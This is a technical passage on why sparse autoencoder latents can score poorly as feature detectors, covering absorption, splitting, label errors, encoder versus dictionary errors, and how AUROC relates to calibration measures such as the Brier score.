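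A feature can score well above chance without having its own latent. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of inputs and golden retrievers in 1%, and the dictionary has a perfect dog latent but none for retrievers. The dog latent fires on every retriever and on about 9% of the other inputs, so its AUROC for retrievers is 0.95, even though only one in ten of its firings is on a retriever. If the dictionary instead has a perfect retriever latent but none for dogs, the retriever latent fires on one dog in ten and on nothing else, and its AUROC for dogs is only 0.55. For rare features, AUROC penalizes latents that are too broad much less than those that are too narrow.

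An autoencoder with enough latents can still miss rare features if they don't appear often enough in training for it to learn them. A feature on one token in a million would appear only about 50 times in the 50 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B. In their synthetic test, JumpReLU's poor original score on rare features can't be due to a shortage of latents, since there was one latent per feature and changes to the training raised the score.

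### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a specific latent represents a general feature on some inputs, and the general latent does not fire there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A is for Absorption* with the features "starts with S" and "short". Every occurrence of the word "short" has both features. An autoencoder could use a separate latent for each, with both firing on "short". But it can reconstruct the activations equally well if the "short" latent's decoder direction includes the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word.

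The second solution is sparser. If both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the separate latents have values of 1 each, for a total of 2, while the combined latent needs a value of only √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on either the number of active latents or the sum of their values therefore favors absorption.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four synthetic features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside a general feature, present in 25%. The latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, so its recall was 80%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90.

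The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a supervised probe for "starts with S" as the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature. Removing the part of its direction that matched the probe eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling, which is strong evidence that the "short" latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

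"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. It counts a case only when the probe detects a word's first letter, all the main latents for that letter are silent, and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. According to the paper, this count probably underestimates the true rate.

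But absorption alone doesn't usually bring a score close to chance. An F1 of 0.81 requires a recall of at least 68%, so the AUROC of the "starts with S" latent was probably at least 0.84. If specific latents absorb a share s of a feature's occurrences and the general latent never fires when the feature is absent, the general latent's AUROC is 1 − s/2. The specific latents would have to absorb 90% of the occurrences to lower it to 0.55.

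Absorption can also be partial. The first-letter test in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the main latents don't fire from those in which they contribute less of the feature than they should and other latents supply some of the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports a similar "soft" form, in which both latents fire but the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced full absorption but not the soft form. Soft absorption barely affects AUROC because it changes only A. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, lowering A from 1 to 0.5 reduces the AUROC by only 0.0045.

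*HiPACE* (2026) uses the term for a different outcome, in which one latent represents a whole family and the specific features have no latents of their own. Suppose k members of the family are present. Each has a component of squared length α² that the shared direction lacks, and each firing adds λ to the loss. Separate latents cost kλ. The shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², so it is cheaper when

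λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two members present, the shared latent gives a lower loss when λ is above 0.5. Like the dog latent above, the shared latent could still have a high AUROC for a rare member of the family.

### Splitting, and features that aren't single directions

A feature can also split into several latents that each cover a recognizable part of it. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for the capital and lowercase forms of an initial L. If m latents each fire on an equal, separate share of a feature's examples and never fire when the feature is absent, each has an AUROC of 1/2 + 1/(2m). This is 0.75 for two latents and 0.55 for ten, even though the latents together detect the feature perfectly.

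To find such groups, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the k most useful latents, increasing k by one each time. They counted a split when an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 rose sharply when they added the second latent, but for N it stayed about the same. Absorption is harder to detect this way because many words may each have their own latent, and each latent adds little to F1.

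Some features have more than one dimension, and an autoencoder can also split these among many latents. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, each latent learned to fire on one arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens. A latent that fires on a twentieth of the circle has an AUROC of at most 0.525 for the whole feature.

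A common multidimensional feature could also take latents away from rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features because most of its latents went to a single multidimensional feature. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When the points in such a feature also varied in their distance from the center, adding latents soon stopped helping.

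A single direction can also mean different things in different texts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found pairs of frequently firing latents that seemed to follow whatever topics a text was about. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. They pushed a language model's activations toward one latent of each pair and had another model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a latent could have an overall AUROC of 0.5 against labels for a fixed topic, even if it separates topics well within each text.

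### Correlated features mixed into one latent

An autoencoder with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features. Suppose feature 1 has a latent and feature 2 doesn't, but feature 2 is present in 30% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and almost never elsewhere. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the best decoder direction for the latent is the direction of feature 1 plus 0.3 times that of feature 2, because this is the average input on which the latent fires. If the encoder's direction shifts in the same way, the latent may also start firing on feature 2 alone.

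Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations in SynthSAEBench. Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect from mixing. The effect was small, perhaps because overlapping directions and hierarchies had already caused most of the errors.

A latent that responds to a second feature as well as the intended one will rarely score near chance for that reason. If it always fires on the intended feature and the second feature makes it fire just as strongly on 5% of the other inputs, its AUROC is still 0.975. The second feature would have to be present in 90% of the other inputs to lower the AUROC to 0.55.

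### Latents that switch off when features combine

A latent may detect a feature that appears alone but miss it when other features are present. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave language models short sentences about an object, such as a shovel, then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow", and recorded which latents fired on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents that fired on the plain noun stopped firing when adjectives were added, and more stopped as the number of adjectives increased. The latents therefore did not work like a list of properties, in which "yellow shovel" would keep the shovel latents and add some for yellow.

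Some loss is unavoidable with TopK, since every new latent has to replace another, but the pattern was similar in other kinds of autoencoder. Bolik and colleagues argue that interference from overlapping directions is too weak to fully explain the loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates, so absorption isn't a sufficient explanation either.

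To see whether the information had been there earlier, Bolik and colleagues applied each autoencoder to the model's earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. On the noun, about 80% of these latents had pre-activations close to zero, and few had strongly negative ones. In most of these cases, the network therefore seems to have removed the latent's direction from the noun's activations without making them point strongly the opposite way.

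The 20% to 60% isn't an estimate of lost recall for features such as "shovel", because some of the lost latents may have detected something that the adjective changed, such as the noun coming directly after "a". Language models' descriptions of the lost latents were also slightly less accurate than their descriptions of the others. Still, the results are a good reason to test latents on varied text. A latent that fires on every plain mention of an object but on only 60% of mentions with adjectives has an AUROC of at most 0.8 on the latter.

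### Wrong labels and wrong pairings

Wrong labels can make a perfect latent look useless. Let a be the share of inputs labeled as having the feature that actually lack it, and b the share of inputs labeled as lacking it that actually have it. If the errors are unrelated to the latent's values once one knows whether the feature is present, then

measured AUROC = 1/2 + (true AUROC − 1/2)(1 − a − b)

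Suppose 1,000 of a million tokens have a feature, and an annotator finds them all but wrongly labels 1% of the others. The annotator marks 10,990 tokens, of which 9,990 lack the feature, so a is 0.91. A perfect latent would have a measured AUROC of 0.55. If the annotator instead missed half the occurrences but made no false labels, b would be 0.0005 and the measured AUROC would be 0.9997. For a rare feature, false labels therefore lower AUROC much more than missed occurrences do.

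Pairing a feature with the wrong latent usually gives a score near 0.5, because the latent then fires about equally often with and without the feature. Scoring the other latents can reveal a wrong pairing. Chanin and colleagues tested two ways of pairing latents with first-letter features. They chose either the latent whose encoder direction was closest to a supervised probe or the latent most useful to a classifier. The results were similar, so pairing errors are unlikely to explain why the latents did worse than the probes.

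### Scores below 0.5

A score slightly below 0.5 may be due to sampling error. A score far below 0.5 means that the latent tends to be higher when the feature is absent. AUROC can't be lower than (1 − f)/2, where f is the false positive rate, so such a score requires a latent that often fires when the feature is absent. A score of 0.3, for instance, requires a false positive rate of at least 40%.

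Absorption can produce scores below 0.5 for specific features. In the four-feature test of Chanin and colleagues, the general latent never fired when the specific feature was present but fired on about 21% of the other inputs, so its AUROC for the specific feature was about 0.39. Features that exclude each other have the same effect, as when a latent for dogs is scored as a detector of birds.

Another cause is a pair of latents that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues found that most latents firing on more than 30% of tokens had a near-opposite partner, and the two together covered both ends of one line. Suppose inputs fall on the positive side of the line 80% of the time when they have a feature and 30% of the time when they don't. If one latent fires on the positive side and the other on the negative side, and how strongly they fire gives no further information about the feature,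 their AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.25. Matching rules that ignore the sign of the similarity, such as the one in SynthSAEBench, can match a feature to the wrong latent in the pair.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* ranks latents by oriented AUROC, which usually means the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This finds latents that activate less when the feature is present, but it also gives useless latents two chances to score well. With 50 texts in each class, it would raise the expected best score among 16,384 useless latents from about 0.73 to 0.74. The researcher should choose the orientation on the selection data and keep it for the test. If it were chosen on the test data, even a single useless latent would have an expected score of about 0.55 with 50 texts in each class.

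### Telling the causes apart

Comparing four detectors on the same held-out inputs can narrow down the cause. The first two are the latent and its pre-activation. The third is a classifier trained on a small group of latents, and the fourth is a supervised probe on the raw activations. In the table, "low" means near 0.5 and "high" means well above it:

| Latent | Pre-activation | Small group | Supervised probe | Likely explanation | What remains unknown |
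|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low or high | High | The threshold or TopK competition removes useful values | Whether a lower threshold would add too many false firings |
| Low | Low | High | High | Splitting, absorption, a multidimensional feature or a wrong pairing | Which of these it is, until someone checks which inputs each latent catches |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The feature is rare or lacks a latent, or its information is spread over many latents | Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault |
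| Low | Low | Low | Low | The layer doesn't encode the feature in a form that the probe can read, or the labels are wrong | Whether a nonlinear probe, another layer or better labels would help |
| Far below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | High | High | An opposite latent, a competing feature or absorption | Whether the latent represents the feature's absence or something else |

These patterns are only guides, since several causes can occur together. A latent with a low score may belong to the second row and still detect part of the feature precisely, which its recall and precision would show.

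The comparison with the pre-activation needs a control because even a random direction overlaps slightly with most features. In SynthSAEBench, a typical feature has a strength of about 4.5, and activations have a standard deviation of about 1 along a random direction. The best of 4,096 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with a given feature, giving an AUROC of about 0.66. Testing on held-out data wouldn't remove this advantage, because the direction would overlap with the feature there too. A pre-activation should therefore beat the best of as many random directions as the SAE has latents before it counts as evidence that the latent has learned the feature.

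The group of latents has to stay small, because a classifier with hundreds of latents may recover information that no small group represents clearly. A high score from the supervised probe shows that the activations predict the labels, but the probe may be using a correlated property instead of the feature. If the probe scores low, it may have had too few examples, especially if the feature is rare.

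## Whether the encoder or the dictionary causes missed features

When a supervised probe can detect a feature that no latent detects, either the autoencoder's dictionary has no direction close to the feature's, or it has one but the encoder fails to activate the right latent. The difference matters because replacing a trained autoencoder's encoder takes fairly little compute, whereas fixing a bad dictionary requires learning a new one.

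### The amortization gap

Sparse coding, an older method, has no encoder. For each activation vector *a*, it searches for the latent values h that minimize

½‖*a* − Dh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favors solutions with few nonzero values, and small ones. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single learned calculation. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the training is done once and reused for all later inputs. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's solution and the best sparse solution for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal solution for every input.

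O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the usual encoder, which applies one linear map and then a fixed function to each pre-activation, can't fully match a per-input search for the features. They assume that inputs contain up to K of N features, with K at least 2, and that the activations have M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K), which is enough for the search to recover the features. Under these conditions, the encoder must have a nonzero amortisation gap because its N pre-activations all come from the same M numbers, so they can't vary in as many ways as the correct latent values do.

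For example, suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each input contains two of them, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A search for the sparsest non-negative solution recovers both strengths exactly. When feature 1 is present, projecting the input onto its direction gives its strength minus half the strength of the other feature. This is negative for a quarter of those inputs, so a ReLU latent that uses this projection with no bias misses them. The latent never fires when feature 1 is absent, so its AUROC is 0.875. Its pre-activation has an AUROC of 0.98, and the search has an AUROC of 1. If every feature always had the same strength, all three would have an AUROC of 1. The theorem is about exact values, and the loss in AUROC can range from zero to large.

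O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features per input. They scored each method by the average correlation between each latent's values and the strengths of its matched feature. With the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary encoder, and a per-input search did better still. But when the autoencoder had to learn its own dictionary, a per-input search on that dictionary did about as well as its encoder. Sparse coding, which also uses the search during training, scored over 10% higher than both and learned more accurate directions. These results suggest that better inference helps most when the dictionary is good.

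Their test on GPT-2 small is less relevant to detection. It measured how well a language model could predict a latent's firings from a written description. The median F1 was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the ordinary encoder and an iterative method that they hadn't tuned for this scale. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* supports the case against single-pass encoders more directly. It reports that relying less on amortized inference significantly reduced several problems, including absorption, splitting and dead latents.

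### Withheld combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed a harder test, which uses combinations of features that were withheld from the encoder's training data. Each synthetic input contains k features, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix maps them to a lower-dimensional space without noise. In training, feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list, while inputs without feature 1 can contain any of the others. In the withheld combinations, feature 1 always appears, and only with features from the second half. An encoder that had learned to recognize feature 1 partly by the features that usually appear with it would therefore fail.

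The label is whether feature 1's strength is above 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues choose the latent with the best AUROC on familiar combinations and report its AUROC on both familiar and withheld combinations. Only the familiar score benefits from this selection.

On familiar combinations, most methods had a high AUROC. On withheld ones, the results were very different:

- With 1,000 features, a per-input search on the true dictionary stayed near 1.0 however many features each input contained. As that number rose, the autoencoders fell toward 0.5, and so did sparse coding with a learned dictionary. A supervised probe fell only from 0.97 to 0.88.
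- With 100 features and between 100 and 100,000 training inputs, the autoencoders scored between 0.5 and 0.85, with no consistent benefit from more data.
- With ten features per input and up to 10,000 features in total, the probe scored about 0.93, while the autoencoders got worse as the total grew.

The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from the true strengths. Its score shows that one feature provides little information about the rest. At 10,000 features, the average correlation between the probe's outputs and the true strengths was only 0.07.

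The drop in AUROC between the two kinds of test partly reflects a difference in the negatives, not just a failure to handle new combinations. Every withheld input contains feature 1, so AUROC on those inputs measures whether a latent ranks strong occurrences above weak ones. A latent that detected the presence of feature 1 perfectly but always fired with the same strength would score 0.5. On familiar combinations, it would score 0.83 if half the inputs contained feature 1, because many of the negatives would lack the feature. The test also scores only one feature, which probably explains some of the scatter.

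### Swapping the encoder

To find out which part was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and compared its own encoder with a search method called FISTA. FISTA repeats the update

h ← S(h − η Dᵀ(Dh − *a*))

where η is the step size and S moves every value toward zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. It also adds momentum to speed up the search. Because Dh contains the contributions of all the latents, the updates include explaining away. They started FISTA either from zero or from the encoder's output, which made no difference after 100 updates because the problem has a single best solution. Finally, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary, which shows what per-input inference can achieve when every direction is right.

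With the true dictionary, the resulting values had a correlation with the true strengths of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size, and at least 0.83 on withheld ones. A classifier trained on these values predicted the label with about 97% accuracy on withheld combinations. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features.

With the autoencoders' dictionaries, FISTA helped much less. On 100 features, most autoencoders had correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4 with either kind of inference, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding that learned its own dictionary. Changing λ helped somewhat. For ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on 5,000 features, the best correlations were about:

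| | Autoencoder's encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionary | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| True dictionary | Not tested | 0.95 |

Better inference alone raised the correlation by 0.15, and the true dictionary added another 0.55. The AUROC results had the same pattern. On withheld combinations, FISTA modestly improved the scores with the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, but they remained far below those of sparse coding.

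This is because the learned directions were far from the true ones. At 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.35, and correcting their lengths didn't help. Nearly all of the encoders' firings were also wrong. Each input contained 10 features, and the ReLU autoencoder fired about 120 latents with a precision of 0.009, so it caught about one of the ten. That corresponds to an average AUROC of about 0.54 for detecting whether a feature is present, by the formula in the previous section. JumpReLU fired about 300 latents with a precision of 0.005, and TopK fired about 10 with a precision of 0.03.

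TopK on 100 features is an important exception. Its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only 49% of the TopK encoder's own firings were correct. The encoder therefore seems to have been the weaker part, as one would expect from O'Neill and colleagues' results when the dictionary is good.

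A more powerful encoder still failed on new combinations of features. In an example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. The larger encoder recovered the combinations seen in training almost perfectly, but it encoded the combination withheld from training as one of those it had seen. A per-input search avoids this error because it doesn't learn which features usually occur together.

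Different versions of the paper reach opposite conclusions. The abstract in the conference proceedings attributes the failures to amortization and reports that per-input inference substantially improves results even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The version with the results above attributes them to the dictionary, although its appendix also reports consistent gains from swapping the encoder. At 5,000 features, most of the gap remained after the swap, which favors the dictionary explanation.

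However, sparse coding may fail at large sizes partly because of a shortage of data, so these runs don't show that large dictionaries are inherently hard to learn. They used 5,000 training inputs with ten features each, so at 5,000 features the average feature appeared only about ten times. On the 100-feature problem, 100 training inputs give the same number of appearances per feature, and sparse coding reached a correlation of only about 0.5. With 1,000 inputs it reached 0.98. For the autoencoders, though, more data at 100 features barely helped ReLU and TopK and made JumpReLU worse.

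### Small differences on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared complete methods on eight text classification datasets, using a classifier trained on all of a method's latents:

| Model | Latents | Sparse coding | Autoencoder | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the probe on six. The 0.17-point lead on Pythia is about as large as the reported uncertainty in the probe's result.

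Sparse coding is therefore practical at this size, but these results can't settle the dispute because the two methods differ in both dictionary and inference. A classifier that uses every latent can also do well even if no single latent detects the concept. Finally, the datasets contain no withheld combinations, because nobody has yet built such a test for natural text.

### Inference during training

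Swapping the encoder after training can't show how the encoder affected the dictionary. Training updates each direction according to which latents fired, so if the wrong latent fires, the wrong direction changes. Vafaii and colleagues tested this by changing the inference that BeFOND uses while it learns. Removing the interactions between latents reduced accuracy, as noted earlier, and the loss grew with the overlap between features. Restoring only the inhibitory interactions, through which latents suppress one another, recovered much of the loss. With only the excitatory interactions, nearly every latent fired, and the directions were much less accurate.

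This is the best evidence that inference matters. It is compatible with the encoder-swapping results because poor inference during training can produce a bad dictionary, which better inference can't repair afterward. But the ablation measured directions, so it doesn't show how much the interactions improve AUROC.

The same paper also has evidence that single-pass encoders can learn good dictionaries. On the full-width version of SynthSAEBench, the average similarity between learned and true directions changed as follows when the autoencoders received the training modifications described earlier:

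| Autoencoder | Original training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.81 |

BeFOND reached 0.90, so most of JumpReLU's deficit disappeared without per-input inference. Each modified version was trained only once, but the improvements are far larger than the differences between runs of the original versions. A single-pass autoencoder may learn a bad dictionary because it was trained poorly, so an experiment with only one training method can exaggerate the encoder's effect.

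### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit shows that more expressive inference can also make detection worse. It picks latents one at a time, sets each one's value to the size of its match with what remains of the input, and never revises that value.

Suppose an input contains two features with strengths 1 and 0.8, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Matching pursuit picks the first latent and gives it a value of 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, because part of the second feature points the same way. It then gives the second latent a value of 0.6. These are the right latents with the wrong values, so part of the input is left unreconstructed. Matching pursuit can't go back and reduce the first latent's value. If it has another step to take, it may turn on a third latent whose feature is absent, which improves the reconstruction but lowers precision. FISTA adjusts all the values together,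 so with a small λ it gets close to 1 and 0.8.

This account fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that matching pursuit's F1 fell when features overlapped more. In Vafaii and colleagues' runs with the same number of latents, the average similarity between matching pursuit's directions and the true ones hardly changed under similar conditions. It was 0.71 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.68 in 256. These results come from separate experiments, but together they suggest that the extra errors came mainly from inference.

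Matching pursuit did better with one latent per feature, with an average F1 of 0.78 over all features. In the same setting, the original Matryoshka autoencoders scored 0.55 and the modified one scored 0.83. Matching pursuit may do worse with too few latents because the dictionary then lacks the right latents for part of every input, and the method uses the wrong ones to explain that part.

### Crossing encoders with dictionaries

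Most of these results concern different settings and don't conflict. O'Neill and colleagues show that a single-pass encoder loses information even with the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that better inference usually can't compensate for a dictionary with the wrong directions. The BeFOND ablation concerns how inference affects the dictionary during training.

It is still unknown how much the encoder and the dictionary each contribute to missed features at a realistic size. Testing a single-pass encoder with the true dictionary, the untested combination in the table for 5,000 features, would help to answer this. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that the dictionary is responsible for almost the whole gap, while a correlation of 0.3 would mean that neither a better dictionary nor better inference would help much without the other.

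A fuller experiment would combine every dictionary with every inference method. The dictionaries would include the true one and those learned by sparse coding, BeFOND and several well-trained autoencoders. For each dictionary, the researcher would train two new encoders, one single-pass and one with a hidden layer, and run FISTA, matching pursuit and BeFOND's updates. An encoder trained for another dictionary wouldn't be a fair test, because its latents correspond to different directions. The researcher would tune λ separately for each dictionary and pair latents with features once per dictionary, so that changing the inference method couldn't change the pairing.

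The main result should be each feature's AUROC for presence, on familiar and withheld combinations, along with recall and the false positive rate. An average across features could hide poor directions for rare features behind good ones for common features. If FISTA raises a feature's AUROC on the learned dictionary, the encoder caused at least part of the problem. If only the true dictionary raises it, whatever the inference method, the learned direction was the problem. Some features may improve only when both the inference method and the dictionary change.

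To measure how inference affects learning, the researcher would also have to train dictionaries with each inference method, using the same rule to update the directions. The true dictionary of a language model is unknown, but the researcher could still pair each learned dictionary with each inference method and score the latents on labeled concepts. This would show which replacements improve the scores, but not how much better a perfect dictionary would do.

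## How ranking relates to calibration

A detector can rank every input correctly and still assign poorly calibrated probabilities. Its probabilities can also be calibrated without separating inputs that have the feature from those that don't. Better inference or a better dictionary may therefore raise a latent's AUROC without showing how likely each firing is to be correct. If a detector is calibrated, though, the distribution of its probabilities determines its AUROC.

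### Neither implies the other

Applying a strictly increasing function g to every score doesn't change AUROC, because each pair of inputs stays in the same order, but it usually changes calibration. If a detector is calibrated, a fraction p of the inputs it assigns probability p have the feature. After the transformation, those inputs get g(p) instead, so the detector stays calibrated only if g(p) = p for every probability it assigns. For example, squaring the scores turns 0.9 into 0.81, but 90% of the inputs that had scored 0.9 still have the feature.

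A detector that assigns 0.51 to every input with the feature and 0.49 to every input without it has an AUROC of 1. Yet each probability is off by 0.49, because the feature is present in all the inputs at 0.51 and none of those at 0.49. If a detector instead assigns the feature's prevalence to every input, it is perfectly calibrated but its AUROC is 0.5. *The ACUTE Protocol*, which estimates a language model's confidence from its activations, treats assigning the prevalence to every input as a way to game calibration and proposes a measure that also rewards informative probabilities.

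### Expected calibration error, log loss and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts inputs into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between what the detector stated and what happened:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in bin b, N is the total number, o_b is the share of the bin's inputs that have the feature, and p_b is their average stated probability. Log loss and the Brier score instead compare each probability pᵢ with its label yᵢ, which is 1 if the input has the feature and 0 otherwise:

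log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for log loss, the Brier score and ECE. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, so predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. If the true probability is q, predicting p gives an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. ECE is not strictly proper. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push ECE toward zero by always predicting the overall rate.

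The Brier score also splits into three parts. If the inputs with the same stated probability form group k,

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first part, reliability, is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite its name. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the prevalence π. The last, uncertainty, is the score for always predicting the prevalence. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) traces such decompositions to work by Murphy in 1973.

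The table shows these measures for the ten-input example, where the latent fires on three of the four inputs with the feature and one of the six without it. The uncertainty is 0.24 in every row.

| Stated probability | AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 if the latent fires, 1/6 if not | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 if the latent fires, 0.01 if not | 0.79 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.78 |
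| 0.4 for every input | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 0.51 with the feature, 0.49 without | 1 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.67 |

The last two detectors have almost the same Brier score and log loss, but for opposite reasons. The last one would become perfect if 0.51 were replaced with 1 and 0.49 with 0. The other gives every input the same probability, so relabeling its probabilities can't help. The split distinguishes these cases, which a single proper score can't do.

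The second row shows how severely log loss penalizes confident mistakes. The overconfident detector has a better Brier score than one that always outputs the prevalence, but a worse log loss. More than half of its log loss comes from a single input, which has the feature but got a probability of 1%. Log loss becomes infinite when an outcome given zero probability occurs. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a solar flare forecasting contest in which one forecast had an infinite log loss but a better Brier score than a rival (0.184 against 0.193).

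ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different bins, and the last detector's ECE is 0.49. With five, they fall into the same bin, where the average stated probability is 0.498 and 40% of inputs have the feature, so the ECE drops to 0.098. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by using isotonic regression, described below, to form the groups.

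### How calibrated probabilities fix AUROC

Draw two inputs at random, and let a calibrated detector assign them the probabilities p and p′, with p the larger. The chance that only the first has the feature is p(1 − p′), and the chance that only the second does is p′(1 − p). The detector ranks the pair correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second, and the two chances differ by p − p′. Averaging over all pairs, and dividing by the chance that exactly one of two inputs has the feature, gives

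AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4π(1 − π))

If a detector is calibrated, its AUROC can be computed from its stated probabilities alone, without labels. The calculation uses the average gap between the stated probabilities of two randomly chosen examples, and the prevalence, which equals the average stated probability. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) calls the result the implied AUC.

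Suppose a calibrated detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to 10% of inputs and 0.01 to the rest. The prevalence is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9%. Two random inputs get different probabilities 18% of the time, and the gap is then 0.89, so the average gap is 0.160. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.949. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the inputs at 0.9 include 91% of inputs with the feature and 1.1% of inputs without it.

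Comparing a detector's implied AUROC with its measured AUROC can reveal poor calibration. The detector in the table that outputs probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 has an implied AUROC of 0.98 but a measured AUROC of 0.79, so its probabilities are too extreme. A detector whose two values match could still be badly calibrated, because errors at different probabilities can cancel out.

AUROC and the Brier score can rank two detectors differently even when both are calibrated. Suppose a feature is present in 10% of inputs. Detector A assigns a probability of 1 to 5% of inputs and about 0.053 to the rest, so it identifies half the occurrences with certainty. Detector B assigns 0.3 to a third of inputs and 0 to the others, so it flags every occurrence but also many inputs without the feature. B has the higher AUROC, 0.87 to 0.75, but A has the better Brier score, 0.047 to 0.070. A's few near-certain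 answers give it higher resolution, because resolution squares differences between probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated detectors cross as many times as their ROC curves do, which limits such disagreements. A Murphy curve plots a detector's average loss for every ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. If one detector's ROC curve is above the other's throughout, that detector is therefore the better choice whatever the ratio.

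### What activation levels showed in 2023

For an ordinary latent, we first need to know how the share of correct firings varies with activation strength. Bricken and colleagues measured this in 2023 for a latent that fires on Arabic script, labeling tokens automatically by their characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The Arabic share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5.

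This is close to a calibration curve, except that the horizontal axis shows activation instead of stated probability. It also shows why the strongest examples alone make the latent look too accurate. Someone who looked only at activations above 5 would conclude that the latent was almost always right, although about one in five of its firings overall was wrong.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern more broadly when they divided the activation range of each latent or neuron into 11 equal intervals. One author, who didn't know which were latents, scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Higher intervals fitted the proposed interpretations better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point at a slight angle to the feature they should represent, which would cause errors mainly at low activations.

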